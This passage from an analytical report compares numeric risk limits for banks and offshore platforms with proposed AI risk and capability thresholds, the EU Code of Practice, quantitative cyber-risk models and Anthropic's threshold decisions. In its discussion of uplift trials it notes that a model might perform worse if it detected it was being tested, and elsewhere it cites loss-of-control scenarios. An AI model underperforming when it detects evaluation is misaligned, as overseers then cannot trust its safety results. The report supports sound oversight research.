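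Begley and colleagues also used the boundary between the green and yellow zones to test whether incentives explain the results. A bank in the green zone has good reason to report cautiously to stay there, but less reason once it expects to be in the yellow zone anyway. Banks heading for the yellow zone had 2.38 excess losses in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for those that could expect to stay in the green zone. The first group had only 24 observations, though, and a bank with many excess losses may simply have a worse model. The gap was almost as large among only the banks close to the boundary, which makes worse models a less likely explanation but does not rule them out.

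If the explanation about incentives is right, a fixed number made some of these banks more careful. The boundary at five excess losses applies to how often the estimate turned out wrong, not to the estimate itself, so a bank can avoid crossing it by reporting a higher risk. Offshore regulators could not set such a limit for explosions, because explosions are too rare to show how often the estimates are wrong.

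### Later evidence from other banks

In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) found a similar bias among banks that lend jointly to one borrower. Within the same group of lenders, banks with less capital reported lower risk. This supports both earlier studies, since the banks were again assessing the same loans.

Estimates can also move in the other direction. *Lending in a Crisis under Model-Based Regulation* (Fiordelisi, Fusi and colleagues, 2026) studied large loans by European banks during the Covid-19 pandemic. Banks that used their own models raised their default estimates more than other banks did, even for the same company, which increased the capital they needed. Those close to the minimum capital requirement then cut their lending more sharply than banks with plenty of capital. The study did not test whether the estimates were accurate, so it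 does not contradict the German results. But it shows that banks close to a limit also reduce the risk itself by lending less, as an operator does by strengthening a wall or moving equipment.

Supervision had changed since the German study. Between 2016 and 2020, the European Central Bank carried out 200 on-site reviews of models at 65 banks, partly to make the models' results more comparable. This may have made it harder for banks to report low estimates, though the lending study did not test this.

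### Floors on the models' results

Regulators have also limited how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. The requirement is based on the bank's risk-weighted assets. Basel III, which revised Basel II after the 2008 financial crisis, includes an output floor, under which the total a bank uses for these assets must be at least 72.5 per cent of the total calculated with the regulators' standard weights.

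Suppose a bank has lent €1,000 million, the standard method weights every loan at 100 per cent, and the bank needs capital equal to 8 per cent of the weighted total.

| Calculation | Weighted total | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | €1,000 million | €80 million |
| Bank's model, no floor | €490 million | €39 million |
| Bank's model with the floor | €725 million | €58 million |

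With the floor, the bank would gain nothing from having gone below 725 to 490, or from reducing its estimates further. A bank whose model gives 900 could still save capital by lowering its estimates until the model gave 725. The floor therefore limits the damage from biased estimates but does not remove the bias.

The cost falls on banks whose loans really are safe. If a bank models its risk honestly and gets 490, it has to hold €19 million more capital than its risk justifies. It then has an incentive to make somewhat riskier loans that pay more interest, since its capital requirement would stay the same. Basel II was meant to solve this problem. Earlier rules required the same capital for all loans within a broad group, which encouraged banks to choose the riskiest loans in each group.

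Behn and colleagues support limits on how far a model can reduce the requirement, but they would prefer simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. In a research brief on an earlier version of their paper, Behn, Haselmann and Vig doubted that Basel III would make the financial system more stable, because it made very complex rules even more complex.

An offshore regulator could also use a floor. In the earlier example of an explosion wall, a company that used the lower of a simple result (0.9 bar) and a full analysis (0.5 to 1.1 bar) had an average design load of 0.75 bar. If the full analysis could not reduce the load below 72.5 per cent of the simple result, the minimum would be about 0.65 bar and the average would rise only to 0.79 bar. The floor would matter more if the company knew which consultant tended to get 0.5 bar. Unlike the prescribed Dutch method, a floor would still let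 a company benefit, up to a point, from a better analysis of its own platform. But it requires a trustworthy standard calculation, which may not exist for an unusual platform.

### How much applies to offshore analyses

An offshore consultant has much the same incentives as an auditor in Gujarat. The operator chooses and pays the consultant, both know the limit before the work starts, and the operator can hire someone else next time. A consultant who tends to use high ignition probabilities might lose work even if no client asked for lower ones. But paying consultants from a central fund would not be enough if operators could do the analyses themselves, since the German banks' own staff produced their estimates.

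Random assignment would also be harder to arrange, because a consultant needs time to learn how a platform works, while any qualified auditor can measure soot in a chimney. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor has to learn a lot about each client. A regulator could assign a consultant to a development project from the first drawings to start-up, which would also make it easier to get safety advice to the designers in time.

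The bigger obstacle is that a second team can't check the calculated risk of an explosion by measuring it, as the colleges in Gujarat could by measuring the same chimney again. The team can only do another calculation, and such calculations can differ widely, as they did among the seven teams that analysed the same ammonia store. Paying consultants to agree with a second team would encourage them all to use the same model, even if it was wrong. The Gujarat method is better suited to inputs that people can measure, such as the air leakage of a temporary refuge or the hours that visitors spend on an unmanned platform. Independent engineers could check a random fifth of these each year.

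The German method is more promising for probabilities because it can reveal a bias without anyone knowing the true value. Researchers could collect the ignition probabilities that consultants used for similar modules and check whether they were lower when a wall was already under construction than when it was still a drawing. This would be harder than comparing two estimates for the same company, because researchers would need access to many analyses and would have to allow for real differences between the modules.

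The rules also differ. A pollution reading in Gujarat either met the legal limit or did not, so the false readings collected just below it. A bank's capital requirement rises gradually with the estimated risk, so every reduction in the estimate saves the bank money, and its estimates are unlikely to bunch at a particular value. Replacing a fixed limit with a gradual charge would therefore keep the incentive to underestimate risk and extend it to companies far from the limit, as the ALARP test does when a safety measure is expensive.

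But banks also must keep their total capital above a fixed minimum, and the studies found that banks with little capital to spare underestimated risk more. This supports the idea that a limit distorts estimates most when it is binding.

The 1-in-10,000 rule for explosions has features of both systems, because the frequency is fixed but each reduction in the ignition probability allows a slightly weaker wall. The German comparison would therefore be more likely to reveal a bias there than a search for bunching would.

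## Numeric risk limits proposed for advanced AI

German banks had so many borrowers that researchers could show the banks underestimated defaults. An AI company estimating how likely its newest model is to help someone cause a disaster has hardly any past cases to compare with, and may replace the model within months. Several research groups nevertheless want limits on the calculated risk from AI, similar to those for aircraft and oil platforms. AI companies mostly set limits on a model's capabilities instead.

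### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold, a kind of risk acceptance criterion, is a limit on the probability of a given harm, such as a 1-in-10,000 chance a year that someone uses a model to kill 1,000 people. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as breaking into a simulated company network without human help, that triggers safeguards or a halt.

A company can test a model's capabilities directly. To estimate the risk, it also has to know how many people would attempt an attack, what they could do without the model, and how well their victims could defend themselves. Two equally capable models can pose very different risks if anyone can use one and only vetted customers can use the other.

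*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) made an early case for risk thresholds and described two ways to use them. A company can estimate the risk before each major decision and compare it with the threshold, as oil companies do. Or it can work out in advance which capability would push the risk over the threshold, then test each new model for that capability. The paper recommended relying mainly on capability tests, because risk estimates are much less reliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and nobody has a good understanding of why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about potential attackers.

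For the same reason, they did not want a risk estimate to determine where to set a capability threshold or whether a company may release a model. A result above the risk threshold might instead require the company to inform its board or the regulator, or to test the model more thoroughly.

Koessler and colleagues expected a risk threshold to affect companies' honesty in two opposite ways. A company that sets its threshold in advance cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But the threshold also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, which is easy to defend because the risk is uncertain. Using the estimate only to set capability thresholds weakens this incentive but does not remove it. The estimate then affects any particular release less directly, but a lower estimate still justifies a higher capability threshold. An error in the estimate would also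 affect every model the company tests against that threshold, as with the standard design rules for Norwegian platforms.

They suggested that regulators could check the estimates or make their own, and that companies could be required to use more assessors, including outsiders. A company could also divide an attack into stages and ask a different person to estimate each one. None of these people would then know whether the final result was close to the limit, so they could not aim for a figure just below it. They could still all err in the same direction. If five assessors each put their stage's probability 10 per cent too low, the product is 41 per cent too low (1 − 0.9⁵).

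Some critics reject risk thresholds for AI altogether. They compare AI models to electricity, which has so many uses that its producers cannot foresee or take responsibility for all the consequences. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, but think regulators can deal with it by specifying which harms count. A threshold might cover only single events that cause large-scale harm, where no other company stands between the developer and the attacker. This addresses responsibility, but does not make the probability of those events any easier to estimate.

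### From a tolerated risk to a test score

SaferAI, a research organisation, has worked out in more detail how a limit on risk could guide daily decisions. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose the following steps:

1. Set a risk tolerance, which is the level of risk that the company commits not to exceed.
2. Choose a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of hacking skills, and a threshold for it.
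3. Choose a measurable sign of protection, such as how often users get around the model's safeguards, and the level it must reach once the model passes the danger threshold.
4. If the protection cannot reach that level, put development on hold until it can.

Setting any two of the risk tolerance, the danger threshold and the required protection determines the third. Campos and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical rule. If a model solves 60 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the company must protect it at a specified security level to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent a year.

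Outsiders could check the test score and auditors could check the security, but it is much harder to check how these relate to the 1 per cent tolerance. A company that wanted to avoid expensive security could argue that the danger starts at a test score of 70 per cent instead of 60, or that a lower security level is enough, without changing its official tolerance. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such links are still difficult to establish.

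If a company states its risk tolerance, people can at least argue about it. Like Campos and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that a company without a stated tolerance defines acceptable risk implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, which third parties find hard to scrutinise.

Campos and colleagues compare the risk tolerance to a budget that a company can divide among capabilities, for instance by allowing more risk from coding skills and less from others. This would prevent a case like the five loads, where each meets the limit but their total exceeds it, provided that the shares add up to no more than the whole budget. American rules for rocket launches once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards. Koessler and colleagues report that the regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for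 all three together, about the same total.

### The figures in the proposals

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues try to translate the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into common minimum standards. The table lists the main figures from this proposal and SaferAI's.

| Source | Figure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Campos and colleagues | at most a 10 per cent chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure | example of a tolerance |
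| Campos and colleagues | less than a 1 per cent chance a year of $500 million in damage | invented illustration |
| Anterola and colleagues | $1 billion a year in additional expected harm from cyberattacks | rough reference point |
| Anterola and colleagues | AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for three months | proposed threshold for AI that automates AI research |

The last figure limits the speed of progress, because Anterola and colleagues think nobody can yet model the harm from automated AI research. The other limits vary widely. A 1 per cent chance of losing $500 million is an expected loss of $5 million a year, one two-hundredth of the $1 billion reference point. The 10 per cent chance is 1,000 times the Norwegian limit for main safety functions, although the harms differ.

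Limits in other industries vary too widely to help much in choosing one for AI. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, according to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite.

Some estimates of the risk of losing control over AI altogether are much higher. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which 18 months of AI development at full speed carry a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40 per cent. These figures are judgements made for a worked example, which the paper also runs with a starting value of 25 per cent. If risks were near this level, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would amount to a ban, and assessors would not need precise estimates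 to enforce it. They would still have to convince a company that believed its own risk was tiny, and they would have no past catastrophes to use as evidence.

The unit of time matters too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) expresses the danger as a hazard rate, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. A rate of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 per cent. Part of the danger comes from each month that a dangerous model exists, and part from each increase in capability, regardless of how fast it happens.

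Suppose one increase in capability carries a total hazard of 0.12, and the ceiling is 0.01 a month. A company that makes the advance in six months has a rate of 0.02 a month and breaches the ceiling. If it takes 12 months, it complies, but the probability of catastrophe from that advance is still 11 per cent. Slowing down could help if safety researchers used the extra months well, but nobody could tell from the monthly figure alone whether they had. A ceiling on the total hazard would prevent a company from complying just by slowing down.

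### Who decides under the EU Code

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Companies can show compliance by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or in another way. Under Commitment 4 of the Code's safety chapter, a company sets its own criteria for acceptable systemic risk, determines whether the model meets them, and decides whether to proceed with developing or selling it. The criteria are normally tiers of model capability. The company may add risk estimates, but the Code does not prescribe a maximum probability of harm.

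The Code also requires companies to assign responsibility for owning, overseeing, monitoring and independently assuring risks, according to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the European Commission's technology department. This separates the people who want to release a model from those who check its safety, but both groups still work for, or answer to, the company that would profit from the release.

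The Commission's AI Office is responsible for outside checks. The rules took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. It can also restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

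The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler warns companies in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Four months of enforcement is too short a period to show whether companies' estimates have become more honest.

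Staff numbers are only part of the EU AI Office's difficulty. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the office has to enforce definitions that it has little power over and that are hard to compare between companies. Companies decide what "safe" means, which test results count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Choosing when to stop testing can bias the results, as it does when analysts rerun a risk analysis until it passes. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices that would not tell companies how to choose.

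The division of roles closely resembles the Norwegian one for limits on the fatal accident rate (FAR), which operators also set for themselves.

| Task | Risk to people on Norwegian platforms | Systemic risk under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the criteria | the operator | the AI company |
| Estimating the risk | the operator, often through consultants | the AI company |
| Checking | the regulator supervises but need not approve the analysis | the AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations |
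| Common unit | usually the FAR | none |

The AI Office has an advantage over offshore regulators because it can test a model itself, while they cannot set off explosions on a platform to check an ignition probability. But Norwegian operators stated their limits in a common unit, which let Vinnem show that the limits were loose. If one AI company promises to act when a model gives "meaningful" help to attackers and another when the help is "significant", nobody can tell which promise is stricter, or whether either is strict.

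AI companies also have few safeguards as well proven as the lifeboats and firewater systems that Norway requires. Campos and colleagues observe that there are few ways to reduce the most serious AI risks, so companies control them mainly by limiting capabilities.

Koessler et al. and Campos et al. agree that governments should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk, as Abrahamsen and Aven argued for the oil industry. A company has even more reason to keep its own risk criteria loose if it may be fined for breaking them.

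### Numbers in the law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set numeric thresholds for the severity of harm but not for its probability. They require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, defined as risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Whether a company estimated the chance of such an event at 1 in 100 a year or 1 in a million, the risk would count as catastrophic but would not exceed a numeric limit. Anterola and colleagues point out that SB 53 penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework.

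The EU's AI Act also sets a numeric threshold, but for computing power. It classifies a model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Computing power is easy to check but is a poor measure of harm, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using it only to select models for closer scrutiny.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) described existing threshold definitions as still largely qualitative. It gave the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which it said identifies a real concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

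### How a quantitative AI risk model works

SaferAI has built models for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected damage per year as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

To calculate the probability that the attack succeeds, they divide it into steps such as getting into the network, moving from one computer to another and encrypting the files. They take the probability of success at each step, assuming that the previous step succeeded, and multiply these probabilities because the attacker must succeed at every step. The event tree for a gas leak uses the same arithmetic.

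They first estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help, using police statistics, reports from security companies and past cases. Then they estimate how the factors change if attackers have an AI model of a given ability. They measure ability with two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking exercises, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

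Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine supplied estimates for an attack that holds a small company's data to ransom. The researchers told each expert the hardest benchmark task the AI could solve, and asked them to estimate the number of attackers, the probability of each step and other factors given that ability. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. Ten factors at five levels of difficulty would have required 50 sets of estimates per expert, so the researchers left out steps that were already at least 85 per cent likely to succeed. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them.

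A computer draws values at random from these ranges thousands of times, using one expert's estimates at a time, and calculates the damage for each draw, which gives a spread of possible losses. For the other eight attacks, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five different experts, and one human specialist looked for implausible answers.

### How wide the uncertainty is

Murray and colleagues compared the two methods on the ransom attack. The human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase the damage could be more than ten times those of the simulated experts. For the probabilities of individual steps, the simulated experts' estimates differed from the human experts' by no more than 6 per cent on average and 15 per cent at most. The large differences came from quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated estimates were up to 70 per cent lower.

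The humans also disagreed with each other, especially about quantities and about AI more capable than today's. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was only a third of the figure for attacks without it, apparently because the expert ignored the starting value. In the human estimates, a few extreme outcomes raised the average damage so much that more than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes fell below it.

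The choice of experts is very important if a limit applies to expected harm. Suppose eight experts expect $1 million in damage a year and a ninth expects $100 million. The average is $12 million. Without the ninth expert it is $1 million, so a company could pass a limit of $5 million by not inviting one person. It could also defend the decision, since an estimate 100 times higher than everyone else's looks like a mistake. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the panel, or by requiring the company to name its experts before they give any estimates.

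Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They publish the numbers because experts can see where they disagree more easily with numbers than with words such as "high" and "low". The benchmarks are also becoming outdated quickly. The best models solved about 60 per cent of Cybench in late 2025. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had excluded it from their own indicators because models solved about 93 per cent, which left little room to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

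#### Results far from the limit

A rough estimate can still be useful if the result is far from the limit. Anterola and colleagues start from worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year and estimate that public access to the most capable models of spring 2026 would add $67.9 billion, nearly 68 times their reference point of $1 billion. The starting figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they chose many of the other values themselves. But even if the world total were only $100 billion and better AI defences stopped all the extra low-skill attacks, about $3.7 billion of the added damage would remain.

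The researchers can be much less confident about restricting access to vetted customers. To stay under $1 billion, the restriction would have to cut attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5 per cent of what public access allows. Their central estimate puts vetted access under the reference point, but a high starting figure brings the result close to that point or above it. A company that wanted to sell a model this way could therefore choose assumptions that made it pass, and the researchers have no measurements to refute those assumptions.

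For this reason, their proposed minimum standard for cyber risk does not depend on the dollar figures. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards if a model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at least once, with a fixed computing budget and a number of attempts set in advance. They prefer a threshold of "more than zero" to a figure such as 5 per cent because it is harder to dispute. But the result then depends partly on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and a 92 per cent chance in 50.

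They conclude that nobody can yet justify a numeric threshold for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that there is no record to test the model against. The model's structure is also open to dispute. If an attacker has three independent ways to complete a stage, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, at least one will work 27 per cent of the time. An analyst who counts only one of them makes the attack look much less likely without misstating any individual probability.

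### Two per cent or five

An invented example shows how precise an estimate would have to be under a limit like Norway's. Suppose a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 (0.0001) to the annual probability of a certain kind of mass-casualty attack. Suppose also that there is one serious attempt every five years (0.2 a year), and that each has a 0.02 chance of success without the model.

- If the model raises the chance of success by 2 per cent, from 0.02 to 0.0204, it adds 0.2 × 0.0004 = 0.00008 a year and passes.
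- If the model raises it by 5 per cent, to 0.021, it adds 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002 a year and fails.

The limit has to apply to the risk the model adds, because the attacks would succeed 0.004 times a year even without the model, which is already 40 times the limit.

A trial could not realistically tell these two cases apart. Researchers would need about 880,000 simulated attempts with each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 0.0204 and 0.021 at the usual level of statistical significance. If they used an easier task that half of the participants complete without help, the two models would raise the success rate to 51 and 52.5 per cent, and the trial would still need about 17,400 people in each group.

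Existing trials are much cruder. Anterola and colleagues describe an exercise by RAND, a research institute, in which teams planned biological attacks with or without a language model. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were, which does not rule out a 5 per cent increase. In Anthropic's trials, access to a model multiplied participants' scores for written laboratory plans by up to 1.97. Those results came from small samples without published margins of error, and a model might perform worse if it detected that it was being tested. Even a precise score would not show how many more real attacks would succeed, since an attacker with a better plan still has to carry it out.

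Expert judgement cannot distinguish the two cases either. In SaferAI's study, the human and simulated experts' estimates of the probability of a single step differed by 6 per cent on average, which is more than the whole increase in either case. The other inputs are just as important as this probability.

| Serious attempts a year | Chance of success without the model | Increase due to the model | Added risk per year | Result |
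|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.00008 | passes |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 5% | 0.0002 | fails |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 5% | 0.00008 | passes |
| 0.2 | 0.008 | 5% | 0.00008 | passes |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.00012 | fails |

A company could accept the 5 per cent and still meet the limit by assuming one serious attempt every twelve and a half years instead of every five. Over ten years, those rates predict 0.8 and two attempts respectively, so the record would seldom show which was right. Offshore analysts can at least check their assumptions against the number of leaks.

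#### Comparing each model with the last one

The company also has to decide what "without the model" means. Koessler and colleagues ask whether the baseline should be a world without AI, the company's earlier models or its competitors' models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that companies use this idea of added risk widely but inconsistently.

If a company compares each model only with the previous one, the limit hardly restrains it. Suppose it releases ten models in a row, each raising the chance of a successful attack by 2 per cent over the last. Each model passes, because even the tenth adds only 0.000096 a year. Together they raise the chance from 0.02 to about 0.0244 and add 0.00088 a year, almost nine times the limit. This could happen even if the company's estimates were accurate. A regulator could prevent it by fixing the baseline at a certain date, but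 would then have to estimate what attackers could do today with only the tools of that date.

#### What a rough estimate could decide

If regulators could trust risk estimates to within a factor of ten, they could safely approve a model with an estimated added risk below 0.00001 a year and reject one above 0.001. In the example, these figures correspond to increases of 0.25 and 25 per cent in the attackers' chance of success. A model that tripled that chance would add 0.008 a year, and no reasonable choice of experts would bring the estimate under the limit.

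If a model's estimated risk fell between 0.25 and 25 per cent, the regulator could not tell from the estimate whether the model met the limit, and a company that made its own estimate could usually find a defensible one that passed. Further testing or a decision by the regulator, as Koessler and colleagues suggest, would suit these models better than an automatic pass or fail. The regulator would have to define this range in advance, since otherwise a company could accept an estimate that passed and plead uncertainty about one that failed.

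## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

AI companies already face this choice when a test score reaches one of their own thresholds. In September 2026, Anthropic tested how well its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), a version without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong and weaker models, and because the people the model had to influence were simulated.

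Both are reasonable grounds for distrusting a high score. But the second applies equally to a low score, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company would also have set aside a reassuring result.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has thresholds for weapons and for the automation of research. OpenAI's framework has thresholds for hacking, among other things. Each company decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold.

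### Known weapons and a cut-off of 0.80

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The automated tests for CB-1 have numeric cut-offs, and Anthropic considers scores that reach them notable.

| Test | Cut-off | Mythos 5.1 | Change to the test |
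|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 | none reported |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 | updated shortly before |
| DNA screening test | all 10 cases for "low concern" | 1 of 10 | Anthropic intends to drop it |

Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model had crossed CB-1, but treated it as if it had. To its credit, the company did not look for a reason to discount the 0.81, which was barely above the cut-off. But the decision required little extra work, because Anthropic had treated earlier models the same way and so already had filters for dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model.

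The update to the image questions shows how much a small change in a test can matter. Anthropic published scores on both versions for two earlier models. Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Shifts of this size make no difference when the cut-off is 0.221, but a fall of 0.03 would have taken the score of 0.81 below 0.80.

Anthropic wants to drop the DNA test because it doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work. This was the only one of the three tests on which the model fell short of the cut-off, so dropping it removes a reassuring result. A wish to make the model look safe would therefore not explain the change.

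A capability threshold protects people only if the safeguards it triggers work. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. It then raised its assessment of the risk from known weapons, though not above "low".

### Novel weapons and a threshold without a number

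The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new kinds of weapon. A model crosses it if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom even a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic judges this mainly from exercises in which experts rate the model's help and the resulting plans. It has not published a score that would determine whether a model has crossed the threshold.

| Model | Main result | Decision on CB-2 |
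|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | no plan was both greatly improved by the model and credible | not crossed |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards | not crossed, but "a much less clear judgment" |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | median rating of 2 out of 4 from biology experts | not crossed, with "some uncertainty" |
| Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | no plan rated above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | not crossed |

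The April result comes from *CB Threat Models*, part of an online summary of that model's system card, and the June judgement comes from Anthropic. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the November figures in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed CB-2, but asks what higher number would have led Anthropic to conclude that it had.

The question matters because the results are mixed. Feasibility stayed low, but graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. If the next model scored 5 out of 10 for feasibility and saved 25 working days, Anthropic could defend either decision.

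Mowshowitz also doubts that comparing each model mainly with its predecessor will catch a sudden improvement in advance. Each model is slightly better than the last, and at some point someone may find a way around the remaining weaknesses.

Anthropic could reply that a cut-off on expert ratings would be no more reliable than its own judgement. In September, two chemistry experts rated the help from Mythos 5.1 at 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third rated it 0. Replacing one of the first two experts with another who gave a 0 would have lowered the median from 3 to 0. A company with a fixed cut-off could therefore stay below it by choosing which experts to ask, as in the earlier example of nine security experts.

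#### A narrower definition

The definition of CB-2 changed during this period. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and AI research among the changes since the previous report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers the new focus on replacing scarce experts a reasonable main scenario, but worries that it leaves out other ways a model could help someone develop a new weapon.

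For example, a model that makes an ordinary team ten times faster might be very dangerous without replacing any specialist. Under the new wording, Anthropic could conclude that such a model had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic could show whether the change affected any decision by judging Mythos 5, its least clear case in the first half of the year, under both definitions.

Whether Anthropic declares CB-2 crossed may matter less than it seems, because the company restricted access to some biology capabilities of Mythos 5 and 5.1 even though it judged that neither model had crossed it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company also sells Mythos 5.2 to the public only as Fable 5.2, the same model with strong biology safeguards, and organisations must apply for the less restricted version. If CB-2 would have required little beyond these measures,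 Anthropic had little reason to avoid declaring it crossed.

The news site gentic.news argues that thresholds have a different flaw, which is that defining one by a final, dangerous ability biases judgements towards "not crossed". It says intermediate warning levels would make companies more cautious. This is plausible. No one can safely test whether a model can help to build and use a new weapon from beginning to end, so some evidence will always be missing, and a company can treat that gap as a reason to delay declaring the threshold crossed.

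### Twice the pace of AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research does contain a number. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the wording that took effect in July 2026. A model crosses the threshold when two conditions hold:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress in AI capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
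2. The increase is plausibly due to AI doing the research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

An earlier measurement had already exceeded a factor of two. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reported a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, another part of the online summary, the company found that progress had become 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast, depending on how it measured the change. It still judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, because it had interviewed its researchers and traced the gains to specific human discoveries.

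The result can therefore depend on how a company attributes its progress. Suppose its models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale of ability and now gain 21, which is 2.1 times as fast. If the company credits 2 of the 11 additional points to its human researchers, the AI contribution raises the rate to only 1.9 times the old one. An outsider who had not interviewed the researchers could hardly dispute that split. The July wording gives a company less discretion, because the acceleration only has to be *plausibly* due to AI.

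In its public report that August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version of the report, where the central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up factor of 1.97.

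The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but obscured how uncertain that estimate was. The figure of 1.97 is 1.5 per cent below 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own estimate for the autumn was about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

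The baseline is also uncertain. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already speeding up the research then, this comparison understates the acceleration relative to a time before AI contributed much.

#### Who thinks the threshold has been crossed

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had crossed what it calls the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic's models had already crossed it. Anthropic wrote in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. When it released Mythos 5.2 a few days later, it again decided that its model had not met the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected.

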